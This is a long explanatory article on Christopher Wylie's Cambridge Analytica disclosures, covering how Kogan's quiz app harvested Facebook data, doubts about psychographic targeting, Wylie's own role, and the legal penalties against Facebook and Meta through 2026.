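# Christopher Wylie's Cambridge Analytica disclosures as a precedent for whistleblowing in technology and AI

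## What did Christopher Wylie disclose, and how did it reach the public?

Christopher Wylie is a Canadian data specialist who worked in 2013 and 2014 for SCL Group, a British military and political contractor, and helped it build the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In March 2018, newspapers in London and New York published his account and supporting documents, which described how Cambridge Analytica had obtained the Facebook data of tens of millions of people without their consent in order to aim political messages at American voters. Hearings followed in London and Washington, and Facebook later incurred large penalties. Wylie became one of the technology industry's best-known whistleblowers, people, usually insiders, who reveal wrongdoing or danger in an organisation to someone who may act on it. His case now comes up in arguments about protecting whistleblowers at AI companies.

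### SCL, Cambridge Analytica and Wylie's job

On 27 March 2018, Wylie told British MPs that Cambridge Analytica was more a brand than a company and had no employees of its own, as recorded in the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee's *Oral evidence* (2018). Robert Mercer, an American hedge-fund billionaire, held most of the shares and SCL held a minority, while SCL's staff did the work. The new name let American campaigns avoid appearing to hire a British military contractor. Mercer invested $15 million, according to a New York Times report republished in Australia by The New Daily as *How Trump consultants exploited the Facebook data of millions* (2018). The firm had also won over his political adviser, Stephen Bannon, by promising tools that would identify voters' personalities and change their behaviour, but it did not yet have the data to build them.

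Accounts of Wylie's role differ. He told the MPs that he joined SCL in June 2013 as research director, and in his *Written Statement to the United States Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2018) he wrote that he was director of research for both SCL and Cambridge Analytica until late 2014. The New York Times wrote that he "helped found" Cambridge Analytica. Bloomberg News called him "a former contractor" in *Brexit vote could have gone the other way* (2018), and the Columbia Journalism Review called him a data consultant. He said he asked to leave in July 2014 and wound down his work until that November's congressional elections. He was therefore there when the data came in, but left before the presidential campaigns that made it notorious.

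### How Kogan's app collected the data

The data came through Aleksandr Kogan, a psychology lecturer at the University of Cambridge. SCL had first dealt with another Cambridge psychologist, who Wylie told the MPs wanted $500,000 and half the royalties. Kogan asked only for his costs and the right to keep the data for research. His new company, Global Science Research, took a contract fee of £3.14, and SCL spent close to $1 million on the project, mostly to recruit people to take a quiz.

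It paid Qualtrics, a survey company, and Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, to recruit participants. The recruits logged in with Facebook and installed Kogan's personality quiz, "thisisyourdigitallife". In *Suspending Cambridge Analytica and SCL Group From Facebook*, Facebook's deputy general counsel, Grewal (2018), put the number of downloads at about 270,000.

Facebook's rules at the time let an app read the profiles of the installer's friends as well as the installer's own, if the friends' privacy settings allowed it. The friends did not have to do anything, and nobody told them. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would end this access. But apps already on the platform kept it for another year, according to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection regulator, and Kogan had reworked an app that he already had there. According to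 Quimbee's *In the Matter of Alexsandr Kogan and Alexander Nix*, a summary of the FTC's case, the app took each friend's name, user ID, gender, birth date, location and the pages the friend had "liked".

The app's reach extended to Germany, where the firm was not looking for voters. Facebook (2018) told German parliamentary committees that the app might have exposed the data of 309,880 people there, only 65 of whom had installed it.

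SCL went ahead in stages. A small pilot checked that SCL could match a Facebook "John Smith" to the right John Smith on the electoral register. A second run in late May 2014 covered 10,000 quiz-takers. SCL signed the larger contract in the first week of June, and data collection ran until September.

The next step was to estimate personality from page likes. The 270,000 quiz-takers had supplied both their likes and their answers to a personality questionnaire, so a statistical model could be trained on their data to learn which likes went with which answers. The friends' data mattered because SCL could then run the model on their likes to estimate their traits, even though they had never taken the quiz. The model used the standard five traits from academic psychology: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. SCL then matched the scores to American voter records,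 which gave it names, addresses and estimated temperaments in one file.

Campaigners call it psychographic targeting when they use such a file to choose political messages for people based on their estimated personality traits. Wylie told the MPs, for example, that people who score high on both openness and neuroticism are more prone to conspiratorial thinking, so a campaign can find them in the data and show them conspiratorial stories until the stories seem to be everywhere. His claims about whether this changed any votes have met serious doubt.

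He also explained that deleting the data would not undo the work, because a model built from the profiles keeps the information in them.

Facebook objected above all to the word "breach". Grewal wrote on 17 March that "everyone involved gave their consent" and that nobody had broken into a system or stolen a password. He said Kogan had collected the data within the rules and then broken them by passing it on to SCL. Grewal was right about security, but his claim about consent is much weaker because it holds only for the quiz-takers. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, a data-protection campaigner who gave evidence beside Wylie, told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that Facebook was relying on a "legal fiction" that users who left a setting alone had authorised their friends to consent for them.

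### Fifty million, 87 million and other counts

The newspapers first reported more than 50 million profiles. If 270,000 people installed the app and each brought in about 185 friends not already counted, the total is 50 million. The number of installs may have been higher. Facebook told the German committees that German installs, of which there were 65, made up 0.02 per cent of the worldwide total, which implies about 325,000 installs. With about 320,000 installs, 160 friends each are enough to reach 51 million.

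In April 2018 Facebook raised the figure to as many as 87 million, about 70.5 million of them in the United States, according to TechRadar's *Cambridge Analytica may actually have data on 87 million users, says Facebook*. This was an upper estimate. WHAS11's *Your guide to Cambridge Analytica and Facebook* reported Facebook chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's explanation that the company had added up the largest number of friends each user could have had while the app was collecting data. Facebook used maximums because it had kept no record of when each person installed the app, and it warned the German committees that its totals might be "significantly larger" than the true numbers.

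Cambridge Analytica admitted to having data on only 30 million people, but it may have been counting only usable profiles, while the newspapers counted all of them. Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica harvested 50 million Facebook users' data for Trump campaign* notes that about 30 million of the 50 million profiles held enough detail to match to other records. Kogan also disputed the source of the data, testifying that it came from a different, earlier app with fewer users, according to BNN Bloomberg. In its complaint against Cambridge Analytica, the FTC (2019) put the totals at 250,000 to 270,000 app users and 50 to 65 million of their friends. Wylie remembered a total well above 50 million, and told the MPs that journalists had used the lower figure because they had documents to support it.

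### From the Cruz report to March 2018

Much of this had been in print for more than two years. In December 2015 Harry Davies reported in the Guardian that Ted Cruz, a Republican senator then running for president, was using Cambridge Analytica's profiles of voters. Leswing (2015), in *Ted Cruz's Secret Weapon*, covered the story for Fortune the same day. According to Privacy International's *Cambridge Analytica data analysis drives Ted Cruz presidential campaign*, the Guardian had already established that the firm held data on tens of millions of Facebook users, had gathered it without their permission and had recruited people through Mechanical Turk. The same piece records that Cruz's campaign paid the firm at least $750,000 that year. MediaPost's *Ted Cruz Campaign Hires Firm To Profile Voters* also described the method, in which likes were used to estimate the five traits and the results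 were linked to voter data.

The report led to little action. Facebook removed the app and asked Kogan, Cambridge Analytica and Wylie to certify that they had destroyed the data, but it did not warn the people affected. Wylie said the request reached him only in August 2016, the month the firm formally joined Donald Trump's presidential campaign, and that Facebook took his word. Cruz's campaign kept Cambridge Analytica on retainer for six months after the report, according to Raw Story's *Ted Cruz also worked with Cambridge Analytica in 2016* (2018).

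Wylie began talking to Carole Cadwalladr, a journalist at the Guardian and its Sunday sister paper, The Observer, shortly after Trump took office in January 2017. He was an anonymous source for her May 2017 article, "The Great British Brexit Robbery".

Wylie had a legal reason to stay anonymous. He had signed a non-disclosure agreement with SCL, and after he left, the firm's lawyers threatened to sue him and he signed a second document, an undertaking of confidentiality. He told the MPs that if he broke it, Mercer could have him "sued into oblivion". He thought he had a good public-interest defence, but it would help him only if he could afford to reach trial. The Columbia Journalism Review reports that Cadwalladr spent about a year persuading him to go public, and part of that year went on working out a legal position from which he could speak.

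Over the same period, months before publication, he took his evidence to the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator. He gave the press, and later the parliamentary committee, contracts, invoices, internal emails and the rates at which SCL had matched profiles to voters. Three binders on a separate matter, the Vote Leave campaign's spending in the Brexit referendum, went to the Electoral Commission.

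Cambridge Analytica threatened the Guardian and The Observer with legal action, and Cadwalladr responded by bringing in the New York Times and the British broadcaster Channel 4 News, according to UC Davis' *Cambridge Analytica*, a copy of the Wikipedia article. Threatening a London paper could no longer stop the story, because three newsrooms now had the material, one of them in New York.

On Friday 16 March 2018, the day before the Observer and the New York Times published their stories, Facebook announced that it was suspending SCL, Cambridge Analytica, Kogan and Wylie. Morris (2018) judged that Facebook timed the announcement to pre-empt the newspapers. Channel 4 News released its interview with Wylie that weekend.

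Channel 4 News also had its own undercover footage. Between November 2017 and January 2018, its reporter had met Cambridge Analytica's executives in London hotels, posing as a fixer for a rich client who wanted to get candidates elected in Sri Lanka. In Channel 4 News' *Revealed* (2018), broadcast on 19 March, the chief executive, Alexander Nix, talked of offering a candidate a bribe on hidden camera and of sending "some girls around to the candidate's house". The company denied using bribes or entrapment and said that it routinely drew out prospective clients to test their intentions. It also called the films deceptively edited, according to WHYY's *In hidden-camera exposé, Cambridge Analytica executives boast of role in Trump win*. Its board nonetheless suspended Nix.

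### What the documents and a named source added

The 2018 report contained less new information than its reception suggests. The 2015 report had already described the method, the rough scale and the lack of permission, and the 2018 report added proof and a witness.

Cambridge Analytica was denying the facts, so rebutting it took documents rather than anonymous quotations. On 27 February 2018, Nix told the parliamentary committee that Global Science Research had supplied his firm with no data. A month later, Wylie gave the same committee a contract, signed by both Nix and Kogan, that referred to an app that harvested data from Facebook users and their friends. The firm had also certified to Facebook that the data was gone, but Channel 4 News, for its series *Data, Democracy and Dirty Tricks*, obtained a cache from a Cambridge Analytica source that contained personality profiles of 136,000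 people in Colorado.

As a named witness, Wylie could also explain what was not clear from the documents alone, including the contracts, the staging of the pilots and the purpose of the shell companies. MPs questioned him and Dehaye for nearly four hours. Wylie estimated that Cadwalladr had 12 to 15 other sources, who were too frightened to give their names.

But the documents and the witness do not fully explain why the story had more effect in 2018 than in 2015. The same documents might have had much less effect in December 2015, when Cambridge Analytica's client was a candidate who went on to lose the nomination. By 2018 the client was the sitting president, and Russian propaganda on Facebook had already made people worry about Facebook's role in elections. Hidden-camera films that did not depend on Wylie's word also came out within two days of the 2018 reports.

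### Facebook's threats and the suspension of Wylie's accounts

Wylie told the MPs that the heaviest legal pressure on him had come from Facebook, not Cambridge Analytica. About a week before publication, Facebook threatened to sue the Guardian over the word "breach", and its lawyers sent Wylie what he called intimidating letters. He told the Senate that he had offered to help the company and that one of its vice-presidents had assured his lawyer it would welcome this. He then learned from a press release that Facebook had suspended him. He also lost his Instagram account. The British culture secretary called the ban "outrageous" in Parliament and said that WhatsApp had removed him too.

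Facebook's stated reason had some basis. Wylie had held a copy of the data through his own later company, Eunoia Technologies, and Facebook had just received reports that someone had falsely certified deleting the data. It suspended everyone who had certified deletion. But the timing undercuts this explanation, because Facebook had known since 2015 that Kogan had shared the data and had accepted Wylie's assurance in 2016 without further checks. If the ban was retaliation for his disclosure, laws that restrain employers do not clearly cover it, because Wylie used Facebook's services but had never worked for the company.

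After the story broke, Facebook also demanded Wylie's computer and phone, although he had already given his evidence to the British authorities who were investigating. On 26 March the Information Commissioner confirmed in writing that he was not a subject of her investigation. Facebook had still not restored his account when he testified to the Senate in May.

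## How much of what Wylie said held up, and what was his own part?

Wylie made three separate claims: that Cambridge Analytica took the data without proper consent, that it used the data in campaigns, and that its psychographic targeting changed votes. Regulators in two countries have confirmed most of what he said about consent. There is good evidence that the company used the data in campaigns in 2014 and for Ted Cruz, weaker evidence that it did so for Donald Trump, and none that it did so in the Brexit referendum. Nobody has shown that the targeting swung an election.

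### Whether people consented

Facebook's defence in March 2018 was that everyone involved had consented. That seemed true at least of the quiz-takers, until the FTC ruled in December 2019 that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people into agreeing. Phillips writes in *Opinion of the Commission* that half of the survey participants at first refused to let the app collect their Facebook data. Cambridge Analytica, Nix and Kogan then added an assurance there that "we will NOT download your name or any other identifiable information". The app still collected each quiz-taker's Facebook user ID, a permanent number that leads to the person's profile.

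The ruling has limits. Cambridge Analytica, by then bankrupt, never answered the complaint, so the commissioners took the alleged facts as undisputed. Two of the three charges they upheld concerned the firm's false claims about Privacy Shield, a scheme for moving personal data from Europe to the United States. The third concerned only the promise made to the app's quiz-takers. Because the FTC had charged deception and not unfairness, the commissioners did not decide whether taking the friends' data without asking them was unlawful in itself.

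Kogan defended collecting data on his app users' friends by citing the app's terms of service. In *Written evidence submitted by Aleksandr Kogan* (2018), he pointed out that the terms let his company sell the data and said that it might collect information from the user's "network". Wylie replied in *Supplementary written evidence submitted by Chris Wylie* that terms cannot override the law, which does not let one friend consent for another. Kogan later partly conceded the point, telling the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that he had thought the terms amounted to consent but "would have a different view now", and that they should have mentioned politics.

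Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020) had better evidence than an unanswered complaint. It reviewed 42 computers, 31 servers and more than 300,000 documents, and found what appeared to be Kogan's Facebook data at several stages of processing. It also established that Kogan had asked Facebook in May 2014 for permission to keep collecting such data after the rules changed. Facebook refused because this would have breached its terms, but it did not remove the app.

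### Which campaigns used the data

The ICO used the seized files to reconstruct what SCL had done. SCL merged Kogan's data on about 30 million Americans with voter files and commercial data, calculated further scores for traits such as partisanship, and grouped similar people as possible targets for advertising. The ICO understood that political campaigns had used at least some of this, and suspected that it had been used in the 2016 presidential election. It could not determine from the digital evidence whether any particular campaign work had drawn on Kogan's data.

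Other evidence fills part of the gap. Emails that Wylie gave to MPs show SCL staff planning to model Kogan's unfinished survey results for a political fund supporting candidates backed by John Bolton, a former American ambassador. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that SCL had admitted using his data for Cruz. He doubted that it had used the data for Trump, because he had heard that Cruz's team was unhappy with the product and because Facebook was pressing SCL to delete the data. The High Court judgment in *Dynamo Recoveries Limited v Alexander Nix* (Moulder, 2024) records similar evidence from Nix, who said the firm gave up Kogan's models in about November 2015 because Facebook's own tools worked as well or better.

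That version suits both men. Wylie answered that the firm had originally trained all its models on Kogan's data, so any campaign that used the models indirectly benefited from the data. This is plausible, but the ICO did not confirm it. It did find that SCL staff were still deleting a database called "kogan_import" in April 2017, five months after Trump's election, so SCL still had the data during the campaign, whether or not the firm used it.

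### The referendum and Russia

The best-known version of the Brexit story was wrong. The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica's only part in the referendum was some early work on membership data from UKIP, a party that wanted to leave the European Union. The data Kogan gave SCL could not have been used in the referendum because it was about American voters.

Byline Times (2020) objected that informed inquirers had never alleged otherwise, but some of the press had. Moulder quotes a March 2017 Guardian article, which said The Observer had revealed that a company part-owned by an American billionaire "played a key role" in the Leave campaign. Two years later, Michigan Public (2019) was still introducing Wylie as the man who had exposed the firm's role in Brexit.

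Wylie's complaint about the referendum was mostly about money. In *Cambridge Analytica whistleblower*, Casalicchio reports that Wylie accused Vote Leave, the official Leave campaign, of cheating and said that voters might not have chosen Brexit otherwise. Vote Leave had allegedly funnelled money to other groups and directed how they spent it. The payments at issue went to AggregateIQ, a Canadian company that had also built campaign software for SCL. Vote Leave denied wrongdoing, but in July 2018 the Electoral Commission found that it had broken its spending limit by working jointly with another group, and fined it £61,000. The ICO examined whether the Leave groups had also shared personal data through AggregateIQ and found no evidence that they had. Wylie was right about the overspending, but that offence did not involve Kogan's data, and nobody has established that it decided the result.

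Wylie was more careful about Russia than some of the coverage was. He wrote that he was not accusing anyone of knowing collusion, only pointing to a risk that Russian intelligence could have reached the data through Kogan, who had a research link with St Petersburg. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the data sat on a server in Oregon and never travelled on his laptop. The ICO passed reports of possible access from Russia to the National Crime Agency, and found no further evidence on SCL's servers of Russian involvement.

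### Whether the targeting changed votes

Psychographic targeting works as advertised only if the personality estimates are accurate enough to distinguish one person from another and messages matched to personality persuade better than ordinary ones.

Kogan said his estimates failed at the first of these. He reckoned that the scores were right on all five traits for about 1 per cent of people and wrong on all five for about 6 per cent. He used age to explain the problem to the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee. A random guess at an American's age misses by about 27 years, and guessing the average, 41, for everyone misses by about 19. Estimates as accurate as his personality scores would miss by 18, but only by making most people middle-aged. Adjusting them to pick out the young and the old raises the error to about 22 years, which is worse than guessing 41 every time. Someone looking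 for unusually neurotic or extraverted voters has the same problem.

Kogan had a motive to call his work worthless, since weak data does less harm. SCL had also paid his company £230,000 for a second batch of it. But the ICO came to a similar view from the firm's own files. SCL relied mostly on free, widely used software. Its models had some success with the people whose data had trained them, but were probably much less accurate for anyone else. SCL's staff worried about the gap between the firm's public claims and its actual work. SCL advertised more than 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults, which the ICO thought was an exaggeration. Wylie agreed on this point, saying that most of the entries in such a file were blank.

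Wylie has admitted that he cannot prove his work helped Trump to win, according to Fox Business' *Whistleblower gives behind-the-scenes look at Trump campaign*. His best evidence was that phrases such as "drain the swamp" and "build the wall" had come out of his team's research before Trump's campaign used them. Even if that is right, it is evidence for focus groups and message-testing, which campaigns used long before Facebook. Cambridge Analytica had reasons to encourage people to believe in its influence, and as late as 2024 Nix told the High Court that the firm's expertise had helped to win the White House. In *How the Cambridge Analytica scandal unravelled*, Clarke (2020) found the idea that the firm was pivotal "ever harder to maintain".

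The study people most often cited in the firm's favour was *Psychological targeting as an effective approach to digital mass persuasion* (2017), by Sandra Matz, Michal Kosinski, Gideon Nave and David Stillwell. Kosinski and Stillwell were the psychologists whom SCL had dropped from its project over their fee. The researchers used Facebook likes as a proxy for personality and aimed advertisements at about 3.5 million people. In one trial, a beauty retailer's advertisements had one version for extraverts and another for introverts. Advertisements that matched the audience's personality drew up to 40 per cent more clicks and up to 50 per cent more purchases than mismatched or unpersonalised ones. The beauty campaign reached about 3.1 million people but produced only 390 purchases.

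Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that the study was not a randomised experiment. The researchers chose an audience for each advertisement, but Facebook's software then decided who in that audience saw it, and favoured people it expected to respond. The people who saw matching advertisements may therefore have already differed from the others, and the study cannot separate that difference from the effect of the match. The study also measured cosmetics purchases, and buying cosmetics is very different from changing a vote.

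A larger and properly randomised test, though of a newer technique, appeared in Science in 2025. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues ran three experiments in which nearly 77,000 participants in Britain discussed political issues with AI chatbots. Personalising the chatbot's arguments added less than one percentage point of opinion change on average. Models became up to 51 per cent more persuasive when trained to persuade, and up to 27 per cent more persuasive when given different instructions. Participants supplied the personal details themselves, so the chatbots had better information than SCL got from page likes.

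An effect of less than a point could still matter in a close race, and fewer than 80,000 votes across three states decided the 2016 presidential election. But the effect would have had to reach the right voters and last until polling day. The experiment measured opinions rather than votes, and neither the FTC nor the ICO tried to measure whether Cambridge Analytica's messages changed anyone's vote.

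### Wylie's work for SCL, and Eunoia

Wylie helped to create Cambridge Analytica, the company he later exposed. By his own account his role was "pivotal" and included meeting Robert Mercer and negotiating with his lawyers, and he now regrets it. Kogan told MPs that Wylie was his main early contact at SCL, urged him to set up a for-profit company and presented himself as an expert in data law. Kogan also wrote that Wylie emailed him the commercial terms of service for the app. Wylie admits to drafting a version after googling some samples, but says Kogan was responsible for finalising the terms and obeying Facebook's rules.

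Wylie also had commercial ambitions of his own. In October 2013, while still at SCL, he was trying to raise money for a start-up that would build psychographic profiles from social media for marketers, according to BuzzFeed News' *The Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower Said He Wanted To Create “The NSA’s Wet Dream”*. The following year he co-founded Eunoia Technologies with other former SCL staff. Moulder describes Eunoia as a competing business and says Wylie took confidential information from SCL to set it up. She also says he left SCL on 30 June 2014, whereas he maintains he left in November. She gave this account only as background to a dispute over money between Nix and the firm's later owners, to which Wylie was not a party.

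Kogan says that Eunoia received all of the app's data on people in the United States, including every page they had liked, while SCL got personality scores, basic details and later about 4 per cent of the likes. The difference was probably smaller than he says, because Phillips records that in 2015 Kogan's company also gave SCL the Facebook data it had used to train its model. Still, Wylie does not deny having the data, though he disputes how much he had, calling it "a portion".

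Eunoia was supposed to supply other data in return but never did, and Kogan says he cancelled the deal for that reason. Wylie says he thought he was helping Kogan set up an academic institute, and that he withdrew and deleted the data when he learned that Kogan was discussing commercial uses with Nix. Kogan called this "a fabrication", though he confirmed that he had wanted to found such an institute. The dates cast some doubt on Wylie's account. SCL signed its commercial contract with Kogan's company on 4 June 2014, when Wylie was by his own account still SCL's research director. The app's terms also allowed Kogan's company to sell the data.

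BuzzFeed News reported in *The Cambridge Analytica Whistleblower Wanted His New Company To Work With Trump Campaign's Manager* that Wylie's company, Eunoia, pitched its targeting tools to Trump's campaign manager, Corey Lewandowski, in 2015. Wylie later cited a meeting between Nix and Lewandowski that spring as evidence of Cambridge Analytica's early links with Trump. In January 2016 Wylie and a colleague also offered Vote Leave a trial of voter targeting, which it turned down.

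Wylie says he never sold Kogan's data or used it for a client, and no regulator has found that he did. He also argues that the Information Commissioner could not have assured him in writing that he was not a subject of her investigation if he had misused data. That goes too far, because she gave the assurance in March 2018, well before she had finished. Eunoia's pitch also complicates his defence, because it advertised algorithms that could predict voters' personalities from their social and consumer data. If Kogan's data had helped to train those algorithms, deleting the data would not have been enough, as Wylie himself told MPs about SCL's models.

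### His accusers, and the documents

Most of the people who attacked Wylie had something to gain. Kogan faced blame for the app, Nix for the firm, and Vote Leave for its spending. Cambridge Analytica hired a barrister, Julian Malins QC, to investigate the allegations, and published his report on 2 May 2018, the day it began insolvency proceedings. Cambridge Analytica (2018) announced his conclusion that the allegations were not "borne out by the facts". The regulators' later findings on the data make that conclusion hard to accept, but some of his details deserve more weight because they came from paperwork. For example, he reported that Wylie's contract made him a part-time intern limited to 19 hours a week. Wylie says he was a consultant without set hours, and gave MPs copies of business cards with the title "Director of Research".

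None of this makes a signed contract less genuine. Wylie argued that most whistleblowers have had some part in what they report, and his own part gave him access to the papers. Kogan, who had no wish to help Wylie and accused him of inventing "many things", also supported the core of his disclosure. When MPs read out Nix's denial that Kogan's company had supplied any data, Kogan called the denial a "total fabrication".

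His involvement matters more where his word is the only evidence. For example, he told MPs that Facebook had slowed Kogan's app in July 2014 because it was pulling so much data, which would mean Facebook had noticed the collection at the time. Kogan told the Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that he had searched his records and found only a message from Wylie, in late June, asking whether a Facebook "blackout" had affected them. Without a document to settle the matter, there is little reason to rely on Wylie's version.

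A set of genuine documents can also be incomplete, and a source who took part in the events has a reason to leave out documents that embarrass him. MPs and journalists working from Wylie's files could not easily check whether he had. The ICO could, because it had a search warrant and material from several other people involved. It found evidence that Kogan's data had gone to Eunoia as well as to SCL.

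## What happened to Facebook and Cambridge Analytica as a result?

Cambridge Analytica closed less than seven weeks after the first stories appeared. Facebook, whose parent company renamed itself Meta in 2021, kept growing, but by the summer of 2026 it had paid or agreed to pay more than $6 billion in American cases connected with the affair. In October 2026 a New Mexico judge ordered it to pay another $25 billion, and Meta plans to appeal. Most of this money relates to what Facebook told its users and investors or how loosely it guarded users' data, and very little relates to what Cambridge Analytica did with the data in politics.

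### The hearings of 2018

Mark Zuckerberg testified to Congress before Wylie did. On 10 April 2018 he answered questions from 44 senators on two committees for about five hours, and the next day he spent about as long before a House committee. He apologised and promised that Facebook would investigate every app that had held large amounts of user data before the company cut off apps' access to friends' profiles. Senators asked why Facebook had not warned anyone in 2015. Zuckerberg answered that Facebook considered the case closed once Cambridge Analytica said the data was gone, and that it had not told the FTC for the same reason. Senator Richard Blumenthal showed him the terms of service of Kogan's app, which allowed Kogan's company to sell the data. Zuckerberg had not seen them before, and conceded that Facebook should have noticed the conflict with its own rules.

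Wylie appeared before the Senate Judiciary Committee on 16 May. Under questioning, he said that talk of "voter disengagement" aimed at African Americans was one of the reasons he left, though he had not worked on such programmes and could not give specifics. Eitan Hersh, a political scientist on the same panel, told the senators he doubted Cambridge Analytica's targeting had worked.

The Commons committee questioned Wylie at length, but Zuckerberg never appeared before it. In April 2018 he sent his chief technology officer, Mike Schroepfer, and the committee complained that Schroepfer had left about 40 questions unanswered. It threatened Zuckerberg with a formal summons the next time he entered Britain. It could do little more, because Parliament cannot compel a foreigner who stays abroad. Zuckerberg did take questions from the leaders of the European Parliament in May, so he was not refusing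 all foreign legislatures. In November, members of nine parliaments met in London to question Facebook together. Zuckerberg did not attend, and Richard Allan, a Facebook vice-president, answered for the company.

### The Commons committee's report and later laws

The committee's final report on disinformation, published in February 2019, concluded that Facebook had "intentionally and knowingly violated both data privacy and anti-competition laws", and that the Cambridge Analytica affair would not have happened if Facebook had obeyed a 2012 settlement with the FTC. The MPs' findings had no legal force. Much of the evidence for them came from internal Facebook emails rather than from Wylie. An app company called Six4Three had obtained the emails in a Californian lawsuit, and the committee used Parliament's powers to make its founder hand them over while he was visiting London. The emails showed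 Facebook managers discussing access to users' data as something to trade with developers.

Some of the recommendations later became law, mostly in a weaker form. The committee wanted online political advertisements to show who had paid for them, and the Elections Act 2022 requires digital campaign material to name its promoter. The committee also wanted an independent regulator to enforce a compulsory code of ethics. The Online Safety Act 2023 lets Ofcom, the communications regulator, fine platforms up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue, but mainly for failures over illegal content and child safety. Ministers dropped the proposed duties on lawful material that might harm adults, so the act does not cover most political falsehoods.

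Parliament has not adopted the committee's proposal that privacy law protect inferences about a person as fully as information the person supplies. Of the committee's proposals, this one most directly addressed what SCL had done, because SCL's personality scores were such inferences. Inferences about an identifiable person often count as personal data already, but the committee thought this protection too uncertain to rely on.

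### Cambridge Analytica's closure and Nix's disqualification

On 2 May 2018 Cambridge Analytica and SCL's elections business announced that they were closing, saying press coverage had driven away almost all their customers. The closure limited what anyone could still do to them. The FTC's 2019 opinion against Cambridge Analytica imposed no fine. In January 2019 SCL's elections business, already in administration, pleaded guilty to ignoring an order from the Information Commissioner to give David Carroll, an American academic, the data it held on him. A London court fined it £15,000.

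In September 2020 the Insolvency Service, the agency that polices British company directors, announced that Alexander Nix had accepted a seven-year ban on running companies, which lasts until October 2027. The ban did not concern Facebook data. Nix did not dispute that he had let SCL's companies market "potentially unethical services", including bribery stings, honey traps and voter disengagement campaigns. The inclusion of voter disengagement gives some support to what Wylie told the senators, although it shows only that the firm offered such campaigns. The bribery stings and honey traps closely match what Nix said on Channel 4's hidden cameras, and those films probably did more to bring about the ban than Wylie's contracts did.

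### The FTC's $5 billion settlement

Nine days after the stories appeared, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Facebook. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception, but it can seek heavy penalties from one that breaks an existing order, and Facebook was already under one. The FTC had accused it of exposing information that users believed was private, and in the 2012 settlement Facebook accepted a 20-year order. The order forbade it to misrepresent how much control users had over their data, and required a privacy programme with regular outside assessments. In March 2018, Facebook denied that it had broken the order.

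The FTC disputed this in its July 2019 complaint, alleging that Facebook let people limit their posts to friends but still let the apps those friends used take the information. Facebook added a warning about this to its main privacy page in 2012, then removed it about four months after the order became final, while the sharing continued. The FTC also alleged that Facebook did not screen developers before giving them access and enforced its rules less strictly against developers who brought in money.

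Other charges had no link to Cambridge Analytica, such as the charge that Facebook used phone numbers people had provided for security to target them with advertisements. *Meta's $50m reckoning*, a summary by the Australian law firm MinterEllison, says that the penalty related primarily to breaches of the 2012 order, and that the Cambridge Analytica affair had brought those breaches to light.

Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9 per cent of its 2018 revenue and by far the largest privacy penalty at the time. According to Human Rights Watch (2019), its new duties included routine privacy risk assessments for new products, independent audits and board oversight. Zuckerberg had to certify every quarter that the company was complying, and he could face civil or criminal penalties for certifying falsely.

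The FTC's commissioners approved the settlement three to two. Rohit Chopra dissented, arguing that the settlement did not change the business model that had caused the violations, since Facebook could still collect as much data as before and use it to sell advertisements. He also objected that it gave Zuckerberg and other executives immunity for violations the FTC had not specified. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, who also dissented, thought the FTC should have sued both Facebook and Zuckerberg, because she doubted that $5 billion would deter a company of that size and because a trial would have made the evidence public. The majority replied that a lawsuit would have taken years and probably won less money, and that no court would have let the FTC redesign Facebook's management as it pleased. They thought Congress should decide on any limits to how much data companies may collect.

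The majority was probably right about what a court would have ordered in 2019, but later events give the dissenters some support. In 2023 the FTC accused Meta of failing to comply fully with the new order. Shareholders suing in Delaware also took up the complaint about immunity, alleging that Facebook's directors had agreed to pay the FTC billions of dollars more to protect Zuckerberg from personal liability. According to *The $459 Million Cambridge Analytica Reckoning Buried in Meta's Teen Safety Settlement* (Kint, 2026), the case settled for $190 million after one day of trial in July 2025, so no court ruled on the allegation. Kint heads a trade body for publishers and has long criticised Meta.

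### The smaller penalties

On the day of the FTC settlement, Facebook also agreed to pay $100 million to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what American companies tell investors. For more than two years, Facebook had told investors only that someone might misuse its users' data, even though it had known since 2015 that Kogan had passed the data on.

Meyer (2018) reported in *A Facebook Fine for the Cambridge Analytica Scandal May Not Be Big* that Britain's Information Commissioner imposed a far smaller fine of £500,000, then about $645,000, in October 2018, after Facebook had tried to get it reduced. The fine was the most the 1998 Data Protection Act allowed. The commissioner found that from 2007 to 2014 Facebook had let app developers take personal information without users' informed consent. The Canary reported that Facebook later dropped its appeal and paid without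 admitting liability.

American users brought a class action over Facebook's sharing of their information with Cambridge Analytica and other outside companies. Meta agreed in December 2022 to pay them $725 million, the largest settlement of its kind in the United States, again without admitting wrongdoing, according to ITPro's *Meta to pay $725 million in Cambridge Analytica lawsuit settlement*. Two months later, Meta told New Mexico, which had sued it separately in 2021, that this settlement also covered the state's claims. Fortune (2023) reported that New Mexico's lawyers disagreed, and the state's case went to trial.

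### The states' settlement of August 2026

On 26 August 2026 Meta announced that it would pay up to $17 billion over ten years to settle claims by American states that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to hook children (Rossini, 2026). The agreement also settled claims over Cambridge Analytica. Kint found that it contains the word "Cambridge" 45 times and includes a separate payment of $459,293,017.80 to 46 states and two territories for those claims. Dinzeo (2026) wrote that Meta had "quietly" used the child-safety deal to remove a legal risk it had faced for years.

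The payment to the 48 state and territorial governments is less than 3 per cent of the headline figure and averages under $10 million each. In return, they gave up all their claims over the affair, including claims based on facts not yet known. New Mexico took its own case to a jury, and the judgment it won a few weeks later was 54 times the 48 governments' combined payment.

### The New Mexico verdict and the $25 billion order

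New Mexico's Unfair Practices Act bars businesses from misleading the public, so the state based its case on 29 statements by Facebook and its leaders. On 25 September the jury found 26 of them misleading. The misleading statements concerned data privacy, hate speech, misinformation and the investigation of app developers that Zuckerberg had promised Congress, according to Law360's *Meta Lied About Data Privacy, New Mexico Jury Finds*.

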